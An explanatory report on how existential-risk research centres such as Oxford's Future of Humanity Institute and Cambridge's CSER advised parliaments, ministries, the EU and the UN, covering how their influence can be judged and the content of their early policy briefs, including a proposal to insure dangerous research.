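# How existential-risk research centres have influenced governments and international bodies

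## Which centres advised governments, and through what channels?

Existential-risk research centres are small institutes, some inside universities and some independent, that study how humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. Their usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics (especially engineered ones), extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest of the centres described here opened at Oxford in 2005, and by 2012 Cambridge and the United States had their own. From about 2014 their staff also advised parliaments, ministries, the European Union and the United Nations. They had no official authority. Only ministers, legislatures and international bodies could turn their recommendations into laws, budgets or treaty texts, so a good deal depended on how the advice reached them.

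### Three kinds of risk

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover from it. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) classes an event as a global catastrophic risk if it is a sudden disaster that governments and companies together cannot control, does serious harm across the world (such as a steep fall in population), or brings down systems on which the whole world relies. *Extreme risk* is a looser term, common in UK policy, for high-impact events of many kinds, including those that threaten only one country.

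If an engineered virus killed tens of thousands of people in Britain and then died out, an extreme risk would have occurred, but not a global catastrophe. It would be a global catastrophe if it killed a tenth of the world's population and the survivors rebuilt within a few decades. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone, or left so few people in such poor conditions that civilisation never recovered. Much of the same preparation would help in all three cases, which is one reason researchers who worry about existential catastrophe can work with officials who plan for extreme risks.

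Official usage is less consistent. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) acknowledges that there is no single accepted definition of extreme risk and adopts one that covers damage at global, national or regional level. Its case studies range from climate change to a reservoir in Derbyshire. The *About* page of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reserves the phrase for threats with global reach. A 2022 US law, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, limits "existential risk" to human extinction. Baum (2015), head of the US-based Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, writes that his institute uses "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what others call existential risk. A minister who promises action on "extreme risks" may therefore mean floods, so the term alone does not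 show whether a government text reflects the researchers' concern.

### The centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years. The fullest account of FHI is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), written by one of its own researchers, who warned that it would be neither unbiased nor complete. FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic. Sandberg lists eight people whom the UK Parliament invited to present, including Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord, the biosecurity researchers Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis, and Allan Dafoe, who set up FHI's programme on the governance of AI in 2017. Dafoe also spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze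 FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Dafoe's programme, which had grown into FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation, so FHI lost a good part of its capacity for policy work before it closed. The faculty later declined to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The Global Priorities Project, an early offshoot that dealt directly with policy, was a joint effort of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014), the project had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time people in March 2014, some of them on FHI's payroll, and "some access to moderately senior government and civil service policy people". Cotton-Barratt, its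 lead researcher, wanted to hire someone with more policy expertise, which he thought was probably not his own strength. He also said the project had already shifted some effort away from policy because other experiments seemed valuable.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a 2011 conversation between Huw Price, a philosopher, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. They brought in the astronomer Martin Rees, and the centre started work in 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. In *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), Tallinn recalled that the three founders had different aims: strong links to the UK government, wider public attention to the subject, and deep academic research. CSER pursued all three at once, and some tension between them remained. The anniversary panel was still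 asking how many of the centre's researchers wanted to become professors and how many would rather work in government or for charities.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is not part of a university. Five people founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement: Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers ran it at first. Its *About us* page now lists more than 20 full-time staff, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking. It is the most openly political organisation of the group and directs its advocacy at the UN, the US government and the EU institutions.

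The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), formerly called Alpenglow (EA Forum, 2021), started around the end of the 2010s. It works from Whitehall, the London district where the main ministries are based, and offers officials what it calls "extra hands". Its founders had worked in government. Angus Mercer had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and had written speeches in the Secretary of State's office (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Angus Mercer*). Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven departments, most recently in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Sophie Dannreuther*).

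Seth Baum and Tony Barrett launched the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in the United States in 2011, after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. GCRI is a think tank that is not part of a university. Legally, it is a project of a larger charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, which receives donations on its behalf.

### How advice reaches officials

The most public route is evidence to a parliamentary committee. A UK select committee picks a subject, publishes a call for evidence, reads the submissions and questions some witnesses in person. The House of Lords inquiry into risk planning, which issued its call on 23 December 2020, received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions. Nelson was one of them, and the peers quoted her remark that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing". Members are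 free to ignore any submission. The committee then reports, and the government must reply, as it did here in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, but the committee cannot pass a law, spend money or make ministers agree. According to the House of Lords, this committee ceased to exist on the day it published its report, so it could not itself press ministers on their answer.

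For researchers, most of the work is making the evidence easy to use. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes CSER's guide to its own methods, which covers the centre's submission to an earlier Lords inquiry on AI. Staff wrote the submission in a shared online document, added diagrams to show how the topics connected, kept it short, and gave each follow-up question to whoever knew the subject best.

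A consultation is similar, except that the body asking the questions will often write the rule too. The European Commission or a UN agency publishes a draft or a set of questions, and outsiders respond by a deadline. CSER staff watched official websites for consultations. Responses go straight to the drafters, who also hear from companies, trade associations and other charities. The drafters have no duty to adopt any of the responses.

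An adviser who sits on an expert group can propose wording for its recommendations and defend it in meetings, which a witness cannot do. The two most important groups here are the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the Commission appointed in 2018, and the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI), which worked in 2023 and 2024. The official body chooses the members, who agree the recommendations among themselves. The other members, often several dozen, can remove an adviser's wording, and the final recommendations are only advice to the body that commissioned them.

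The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also helped to create the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. An APPG is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest. Cambridge students, advised by CSER, had studied how other countries represent future generations and recommended such a group for Westminster. The students and CSER then recruited enough sympathetic parliamentarians from different parties to complete Parliament's standard form. CSER announced the group in 2017 and said that it would provide the secretariat. Because a secretariat prepares the meetings and writes the briefing papers, it has a large say in what members discuss. But an APPG has no formal powers. It cannot summon a minister or demand a reply, and a member of either House must introduce any bill that comes out of its discussions, which both Houses must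 then pass.

Private briefings are the least documented channel. According to Beard and Hobson, CSER's invitation to advise the Cabinet Office came through personal contacts, CLTR helped with introductions and trained the researchers in how the process worked, and the researchers followed scripts so as not to leave out a main point. For work with members of Parliament, CSER's guide recommends one-to-one meetings and a few committed advocates over many mild supporters. CSER also helped the World Health Organization design a system for spotting emerging technologies and health risks, and coached the staff through its first use.

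Briefings are useful because they can reach officials while a text is still in draft and easy to change. Their influence is hard to trace afterwards, because officials decide in private and need not say whom they listened to. Often the only account comes from the adviser, who has an interest in appearing influential.

Some researchers went to work in government. Sandberg writes that several junior FHI staff took government secondments to advise on technology policy. Barrett became a senior technical adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Baum reports in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that Barrett could not remain GCRI's director of research in his new post, though he kept an advisory role there. Officials can draft, comment and object from within government, which outside advisers cannot do. They also answer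 to their department, so not everything a former researcher does in government should be attributed to their old centre.

### Rees and Tallinn

Personal standing gave centres access to several of these channels. Rees, a co-founder of CSER, was also a member of the House of Lords and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The APPG for Future Generations elected him an officer at its first meeting, so he helped to lead a parliamentary group whose office his own centre ran. He was later one of the twelve members of the Lords committee on risk planning. As a member rather than a witness, he had a share in choosing the committee's questions and agreeing its conclusions. The committee also saw a restricted version of the government's National Security Risk Assessment and spoke privately with two successive ministers, which the centres could not have arranged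 for themselves.

In a debate on the report in January 2023, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe described it as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The remark suggests that the government associated the report with Rees in particular, although ministers pay compliments in such debates and Lord Arbuthnot, not Rees, had chaired the committee. It is unclear how much credit CSER deserves. Rees was prominent in British science long before the centre existed, and his standing probably helped CSER gain access to government more than CSER helped him.

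Tallinn's positions were mostly outside Britain. He co-founded CSER and FLI, has given money to the field, and sits on FLI's board, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page. He was also one of many members of both the AI HLEG and the HLAB-AI, and so took part in two of the main official attempts to write down principles for AI.

Other people also link the centres. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to CSER and also became a senior adviser to GCRI. *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on the UK's resilience to extreme risks, had eleven authors, including Ord, Nelson and Lewis of FHI, Haydn Belfield of CSER, and Mercer and Dannreuther of CLTR. So when several of these organisations recommend the same thing, officials are hearing from one circle of colleagues more than from several independent sources.

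### Main episodes, 2014 to 2026

- **2014:** FHI and the Global Priorities Project circulate a brief on unprecedented technological risks.
- **2015:** Bostrom speaks at the United Nations.
- **2017:** The Global Priorities Project publishes a report on existential risk and diplomacy after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry; the APPG for Future Generations starts work.
- **2018–2019:** The AI HLEG writes ethics guidelines for the European Commission.
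- **2020–2021:** The Lords committee on risk planning takes evidence and reports; *Future Proof* appears; the UN Secretary-General publishes *Our Common Agenda*.
- **2021–2024:** The EU negotiates and adopts the AI Act.
- **2022:** The US Congress passes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act; the Biological Weapons Convention holds its Ninth Review Conference.
- **2023:** The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and sets up its AI Safety Institute.
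- **2023–2024:** The HLAB-AI meets and reports.
- **2024:** FHI closes; UN member states adopt the Pact for the Future.
- **2025–2026:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply, and the European Commission gains the power to enforce them.

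## How can one tell whether advice changed policy?

Researchers can get ministers to talk about a risk without changing a law or a budget. Getting officials and politicians to treat something as a problem that needs attention is usually called *agenda-setting*, while *policy change* means a new or altered law, budget, institution or official procedure. Claims about the centres' influence often fail to distinguish the two, and agenda-setting is much easier to show.

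### Five steps from advice to action

Suppose a centre advises a government to keep a reserve of protective masks for a severe pandemic. Its advice can reach five steps:

1. *Heard.* Officials read the proposal, or a committee questions its author.
2. *Named in an official text.* A white paper, committee report or UN resolution mentions the proposal or the danger behind it.
3. *Promised.* The government says it will build the reserve.
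4. *Enacted or funded.* Parliament passes a law that requires the reserve, or the finance ministry pays for it.
5. *Carried out.* The masks are in a warehouse, and somebody replaces them before they expire.

The first three steps are agenda-setting and only the last two are policy change. The order can vary, and a ministry might buy the masks without ever mentioning them in public. It might also have its own reasons for buying them, so even the purchase does not prove that the centre's advice mattered.

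Recommendations from a parliamentary committee belong at the second step, because the committee cannot commit the government. In the *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020), Sam Hilton, who ran the group's secretariat from 2019 to early 2021, cites Benton and Russell's estimate that UK governments implement about 40% of select committee recommendations. Government commitments can also lapse. Hilton reviewed the group's successes in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025) and concluded that a government commitment is not in itself a policy change.

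### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out his theory of policy change in 1984, after studying the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that he rejected the idea that policy is made in an orderly sequence, with a politician identifying a problem, officials working out the options and the politician picking the best. In his theory, problems, proposals and politics develop separately, in three "streams". Attention shifts abruptly between problems, often after a disaster. Proposals take years, because experts, officials and interest groups keep revising them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable, which Kingdon called "softening". The politics depends on whether the people in power have a motive and an opportunity to act, which may take a change of government. Major policy change becomes possible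 when all three streams meet in a "policy window". Most windows close before anyone uses them. Those who do use them, whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs", usually have a proposal ready and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

If Kingdon is right, the centres can be expected to fail for years, however good their advice, and then succeed suddenly after a shock they did not cause, such as Covid-19 or the release of ChatGPT. In 2020, governments would have been more likely to adopt a pandemic plan they had on file in 2019 than a better one that someone began writing that spring. The version governments adopt should also be smaller and cheaper than the original. A centre would then deserve credit mainly for a policy's content, since the shock would explain most of its timing.

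Policy windows are easy to see in hindsight, however, because one can describe almost any success as a window that opened and any failure as one that stayed shut. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars describe the theory superficially and struggle to apply its concepts systematically. Dates provide some check, since the proposal must be older than the shock and officials must have had it to hand when the shock came. Cairney and Zahariadis think the theory looks like a good fit for the EU, where many institutions share power, but a less obvious one for the UK, where one party can dominate Parliament. In Britain, a single determined minister may provide most of the political support a proposal needs.

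### Haas's networks of experts

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, examines how experts affect what governments want. He defines an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Officials turn to such networks when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a crisis. The experts explain what causes the problem, how it could harm the country and which remedies would not work, which narrows ministers' options before they decide. One of Haas's examples is the ozone layer, where a network that drew its authority from atmospheric science framed the issue early and identified policies for governments to adopt. Experts who gain positions in ministries and international secretariats can keep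 their influence after the crisis has passed.

Haas's theory predicts that the centres will have most effect where officials have no settled view, as with advanced AI in the 2010s, and least on nuclear weapons, where defence ministries have had their own experts for decades. It also predicts that official documents will start to describe dangers as the researchers do, and that seats on expert groups will matter more than public campaigns. Kingdon's theory focuses on whether a particular proposal was adopted, but under Haas's a centre could change what governments worry about even if they rejected all its proposals.

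Haas notes that some officials also consult experts to get support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it goes wrong. A minister who quotes a researcher may therefore not have learned anything from them.

It is doubtful whether the centres fully fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. He separates such communities from interest groups partly by their response to evidence, since their members would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs. Existential-risk researchers do share values and a policy aim. But much of what they study has never happened, so contrary findings are hard to obtain, and other experts dispute how likely some of the dangers are. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who did describe the AI safety field as an epistemic community.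 They observed its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, traced its influence to factors including close networks and shared jargon, and warned that its members might come to think too much alike.

### Hilton's three scores

Neither theory gives a way to divide credit when several organisations worked for the same change. Hilton's method, which the 2025 retrospective sets out in a footnote, gives each policy change three scores. *Impact level* is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advances the organisation's own long-term goals, whether or not those goals are good. *Attribution* is the organisation's share of the meaningful work that outsiders did to bring the change about, so all the organisations' shares add up to 100%. *Counterfactual impact* is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation, and these figures can add up to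 far more or less than 100%.

In a hypothetical case, a law obliges companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers. A university centre designs the checks, a think tank drafts the clauses, a parliamentary group finds an MP to introduce them, a trade association persuades its members to cooperate, and a charity pays for the trial that reassures the finance ministry. Each does a fifth of the work, and the law would have failed without any one of them. Each body therefore has 20% attribution and 100% counterfactual impact, which add up to 100% and 500% across the five bodies.

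If a law needed the work of five bodies, each can truthfully say that the law would not exist without it, but a donor who added up their claims would count five laws. Suppose instead that all five had sent the minister the same proposal, and that any one letter would have been enough. Splitting the credit equally would still give each body 20%, but each one's counterfactual impact would be zero, because the law would have passed without its letter.

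Hilton's definition of attribution leaves out ministers and civil servants, so a centre with 50% attribution may have done half the lobbying for a change that officials had mostly prepared themselves. The counterfactual score should account for this, but it relies on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. In *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), the group's staff call measuring attribution "incredibly difficult" and concede that one success came so easily that the government may have been planning it already. Scores can also change greatly in hindsight. In 2025, Hilton cut one of the group's attribution scores from 95% to 45%.

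### Centres' own reports

A centre's own report is often the only record of its private briefings, and it is written partly for donors. Brian and Hilton state that a secondary purpose of their report was to show funders what an active parliamentary group could do. Hilton later complained that such reports, even within effective altruism, often count meetings and newspaper mentions as impact.

Brian and Hilton were more careful. They listed press coverage and requested endorsements as "traction", separately from policy changes. But both policy changes they reported, a UK commitment to review risk assessment and Scottish plans for a future generations commissioner, were promises. They also asked contacts outside Parliament for feedback, and every respondent agreed that the group had helped their work. The reported percentages are consistent with a sample of eleven, and people the group had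 not helped had little reason to reply.

Admissions that go against the author's interest are worth more, and they make the rest of a self-assessment more trustworthy. Brian and Hilton had spoken to UN staff before the Secretary-General published *Our Common Agenda*, but they rated their role in it as negligible and thought it would have happened without them.

### Case studies for the Research Excellence Framework

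Universities have a financial reason to report influence. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic assessment of university research, helps determine how much public money each university receives. Part of the assessment is based on impact case studies, which UKRI (2023), the national research funder, describes as five-page documents on a project's impact and the research behind it. Universities submitted 6,781 of them in 2021. The REF definition of impact covers effects on culture or quality of life as well as on public policy, so a case study can score well without any policy change. CSER's *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* also defines "policy impact" broadly, to include personal skills and the understanding of ethical issues.

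In the 2014 exercise, the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* credited research by Bostrom and others with "considerable impact on policy". Its evidence was mostly advisory roles, lectures and interviews. Bostrom had advised a US State Department forum, the arms company BAE Systems and the insurer Amlin, which later contributed £900,000 to joint research with FHI. He had also sat on a World Economic Forum council that proposed an international mechanism to prevent catastrophes. A US presidential commission on bioethics received a report from a meeting he had advised, and speakers at the commission's session cited him several times. Oxford named no law, budget or procedure that a government had changed as a result, and the only written testimony it listed came from a BBC correspondent.

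The 2021 entries are more specific. The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* covers FHI, and the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* covers CSER. Their main claims about governments and parliaments are compared below with the evidence.

| Claim | Evidence listed | Furthest step the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford: Cotton-Barratt's testimony informed a Commons committee's call for a standing commission on AI | The committee's report | Named in an official text |
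| Oxford: after testimony from Bostrom, a Lords committee called for more PhD places in AI and for grant applicants to consider misuse | The committee's report | Named in an official text |
| Cambridge: CSER's research led to the APPG for Future Generations | Statement from a member of the group's secretariat | Heard |
| Cambridge: CSER advised on a draft Future Generations Bill, which includes some of its recommendations | Statement from the group's co-chair, Lord Bird, who led the bill | Named in an official text |
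| Cambridge: CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI | CSER's own advice to the Commission | None: a submission does not prove that anyone read it |
| Cambridge: CSER inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | Statement from a professor at Tampere University | Heard |

Oxford placed its committee examples under the heading "Changed policy regarding future of AI", although a committee's recommendation is not government policy. It is also unclear whether the committees would have written something different without FHI. For example, one would expect many university witnesses to request more money for PhD places.

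The Cambridge testimonials are better evidence of counterfactual impact, at least where the witness made the decision. Lord Bird confirmed that his campaign would not have started without CSER. He was in a position to know, but he also co-chaired a group that CSER had helped to create. For the Finnish report, a ministry official would have been a better witness than a professor. Both universities had to keep their accounts to about 750 words and ten references, so they may have left out some evidence.

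### Texts, witnesses and guest lists

Comparing a centre's submission with the official text is a stricter test. The best evidence is an unusual phrase or number that is absent from the draft but appears in both the submission and the final version. Even then, other respondents may have proposed the same thing, so one has to read their submissions too. A match on something as general as "AI should be safe" is almost no evidence. The method also misses some influence, because officials reword what they borrow and private briefings often leave no text to compare.

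Citations are easier to count. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) reports an earlier finding that policy documents had cited only about 1.12% of some 12.3 million papers published from 2012 to 2018. A citation therefore shows unusual attention, but an official report may cite a paper only as background. A footnote in a Lords committee's report, for example, cites FHI and CSER's joint report on the malicious use of AI, and Cambridge listed the committee's report among its evidence.

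Officials know what they read and what other pressures they faced, but they often cannot speak openly, and they tend to be polite to people who have helped. The Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the government's 2021 review of security and foreign policy, but a letter of thanks is weak evidence that the contribution changed the review. It would be more useful to know what officials had planned to do before the advice arrived, preferably from a document written at the time.

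Lists of participants prove that a centre had access to policymakers, but little else. Cambridge's case study includes invitation-only meetings at Ditchley Park and Wilton Park, two conference venues for diplomats and officials, with copies of the event web pages as evidence. Someone from CSER attended, but the pages don't show whether anyone there changed their mind.

### Academic studies

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed people working for the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, along with others from civil society and companies, about how they saw global catastrophic risk. Four themes emerged: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government. The interviews recorded officials' impressions of who has influence, but did not measure that influence.

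To measure a network's influence, Haas recommends tracing its activities through to the decisions, identifying plausible outcomes that its advice ruled out, and testing other explanations. He also recommends comparing countries and organisations where the network was active with others where it was not, before, during and after its work. These methods are demanding, and Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observed that most research on epistemic communities still dealt with groups of scientists and single cases. For the existential-risk centres, a before-and-after comparison within one country could easily mislead, because Covid-19 and ChatGPT both arrived while the centres were at work. Comparing countries would be fairer, since those shocks reached nearly every government, while the centres concentrated on a few.

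## What did the first policy briefs ask for?

The earliest briefs came from the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Its leaders explained their methods in early 2015 in an online question session, *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*. They worked on the project more or less full-time, while Toby Ord and two others each gave it a couple of hours a week. They thought officials meant well but were too busy to start from fundamentals, so the project had to find out what officials were struggling with, write something short that they could use, and "physically get paper copies into their offices". Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt had tried this with the National Risk Assessment, the UK government's classified assessment of possible emergencies.

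Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt treated each kind of output as an experiment. After writing a general introduction to a topic, they tried a different kind of work to see whether it had more effect. When they had a detailed policy to promote, they hoped specialist organisations would take over the lobbying. This was a sensible way for two people to learn, but it made it unlikely that anyone at the project would push one proposal for years. Yet they thought 5 to 15 years was a more realistic timescale for influencing policy than one to three.

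### The 2014 brief

Their general introduction was the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a twelve-page brief dated September 2014. It had seven authors: Bostrom, Ord, Cotton-Barratt, Nick Beckstead of FHI, Niel Bowerman of the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher William MacAskill, who later ran CEA, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. They named four technologies that might cause a global catastrophe in the coming decades:

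- **Synthetic biology.** Natural selection limits how destructive a disease can become. A designer could get round those limits by combining high lethality, easy transmission and a long incubation period, which occur separately in nature.
- **Geoengineering.** A single country could cool the planet by pumping sulphate particles into the atmosphere, with drought, acid rain or damage to the ozone layer as possible side effects.
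- **Distributed manufacturing.** People had already made working guns with 3D printers. Home machines that built objects atom by atom, if anyone managed to develop them, would make arms control far harder.
- **Artificial general intelligence.** A system able to think and plan in every field could give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, or do great damage while carrying out a task in a way nobody had foreseen.

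Neither the chapter that Beckstead and Ord published two months later nor the project's 2017 report treats the third item, manufacturing, as a leading risk.

The authors gave four reasons why markets and governments would provide too little protection. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit. The dangers are unprecedented, so governments cannot learn from past cases and must agree on how seriously to take a speculative threat. Regulation would impose visible costs on a few industries, which would lobby against it, while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone. Future generations, who have the most to gain, cannot vote.

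They also estimated the expected yearly loss from a technological catastrophe. If the world economy produces $70 trillion a year and never grows, and future income is discounted at 3% a year, all future output is worth a little over $2,000 trillion today. They put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% over a century, or about 0.1% a year, and assumed that one would destroy a tenth of that value. The expected loss is then 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

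The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% came from an FHI survey of people attending a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a neutral sample. The $200 billion is what removing the risk completely would be worth, and the authors did not estimate how much of the risk their proposals would remove.

There were sixteen of these proposals. Three were ways of learning more:

- pay scientists to report on the dangers of their own fields;
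- include unprecedented technological risks in horizon scanning (the routine search for emerging problems) and in official risk registers;
- commission an independent review like Nicholas Stern's for the British government on the economics of climate change.

Four concerned institutions:

- make new governance bodies accountable to future generations;
- encourage a safety culture like the nuclear industry's;
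- open a government contact point where scientists could report worries anonymously;
- require laboratories doing dangerous work to insure against catastrophic accidents.

The authors left the other nine for the longer term:

- put a government body in charge of public funding for the riskiest research;
- register everyone who works in the most dangerous fields;
- make DNA synthesis companies screen orders, verify customers and keep records;
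- offer developing countries safe technologies in return for monitoring;
- use forecasting tournaments and prediction markets to get earlier warning of threats;
- fund vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases;
- subsidise safe virtual environments for testing AI;
- build systems to detect biological threats, especially at ports;
- write emergency plans for the most extreme scenarios.

The proposals were presented as a starting point for experts to revise. They did not include costs or a ranking, or specify which ministry should act on them, so even an official who agreed with all of them would still have had most of the work to do.

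Governments later adopted measures resembling some of these proposals, but the link to the brief is weak. The clearest example is official control over the funding of risky research. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, describe how the White House halted funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, commissioned a review and then issued new policy guidance. The US health department then adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, which Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticised for its treatment of safer alternative experiments. *Virology under the Microscope*, a 2023 paper by virologists, described the resulting oversight as stringent. This proposal thus reached the last of the five steps in the United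 States. But scientists had been arguing about such experiments since 2012, and the brief cites a newspaper report on that dispute. The funding pause also came in October 2014, only a month after the brief, so a short paper from Oxford is unlikely to have caused it.

The US health department had already published voluntary guidance on DNA screening for synthesis companies in 2010, so the brief's new request was to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House told recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen their orders, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision of that policy. The closest match to the proposed independent review is the assessment of catastrophic risks that the US Congress required in 2022, eight years after the brief. Several other proposals, such as broad-spectrum vaccines, were so widely shared that health ministries would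 probably have pursued them without the brief.

### A chapter for the chief scientific adviser

In November 2014 the same ideas appeared in a British government publication. Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, devoted his first annual report to innovation and risk, and outside experts wrote a companion volume of evidence. Its tenth chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), argued that new technologies threaten human survival more than nature does. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is less than 2%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. The same reasoning can't be applied to engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because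 humans have no long record of surviving them.

Beckstead and Ord were more careful about AI than the September brief had been. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. Beckstead and Ord warned against taking this figure at face value, since only 29 had replied and knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in forecasting its effects. They also reported that a 2009 panel of leading AI researchers had been sceptical of such fears, but complained that the panel gave no reasons. They concluded that nobody could rule the risk out, so the government should look into it.

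Beckstead and Ord asked for less in their chapter than the brief had. They wanted existential risks included in horizon scanning, foresight programmes, risk assessments and policy research, but did not repeat the brief's proposals for compulsory insurance and DNA screening. Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote a companion case study on geoengineering, which made no specific request of the government.

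Walport and his co-author Claire Craig, the director of the Government Office for Science, read the chapter but were largely unpersuaded. In the main report, *Innovation* (Walport and Craig, 2014), they cited it as an account of a "very narrow class of risk" and agreed that "we must constantly scan the horizon". In the same paragraph they told readers to be careful of the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology might have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They wrote that the box had been open since people discovered fire. Their formal recommendations covered infrastructure, the use of evidence, regulators and the European Commission, but not existential risk. Both volumes state that the contributors' views are not the government's. The chapter therefore reached the second step, a mention in an official text, but the mention was partly a rebuttal.

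### Insurance for dangerous research

The project developed one item from the 2014 list, compulsory liability insurance, much further than the rest. Cotton-Barratt (2014) posted notes on it that October in *Effective policy?*. He had received positive feedback from people who knew about biosafety and planned to talk to the insurance industry next. The working paper *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* followed in March 2016, and then the journal article *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017).

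The article starts with "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. In 2012 researchers reported making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Supporters said this work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. The US government commissioned a study to weigh the risks and benefits, but its analysts could quantify only the risks. Farquhar and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because analysts can list the steps by which a virus might escape but can't know in advance what an experiment will discover.

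They proposed putting a price on the risk and adding it to the cost of the research. For example, a hypothetical £1 million project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing £50 billion of damage has an expected damage of £500,000, so the funder would treat it as a £1.5 million project. A safer method that could answer the same question for £1.2 million would then be cheaper. Scientists would still judge scientific merit, and specialists would judge the danger.

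Insurers could set the price if the law made laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and required them to buy insurance. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge a fee, which would also work for deliberate misuse, where liability is hard to assign. Farquhar and colleagues pointed to a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which they traced to poorly maintained drains. No one could show that a particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the costs. They also cited the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law that made operators of private nuclear plants strictly liable and required them to buy insurance.

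The paper acknowledged several problems. Laboratories would need more money, and they might hide accidents to keep their premiums down. More seriously, a global pandemic would cost more than any insurer could pay, so the law would probably have to cap liability, which would bring back some of the incentive to take risks. The insurance version is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, which were the project's main reason for proposing it.

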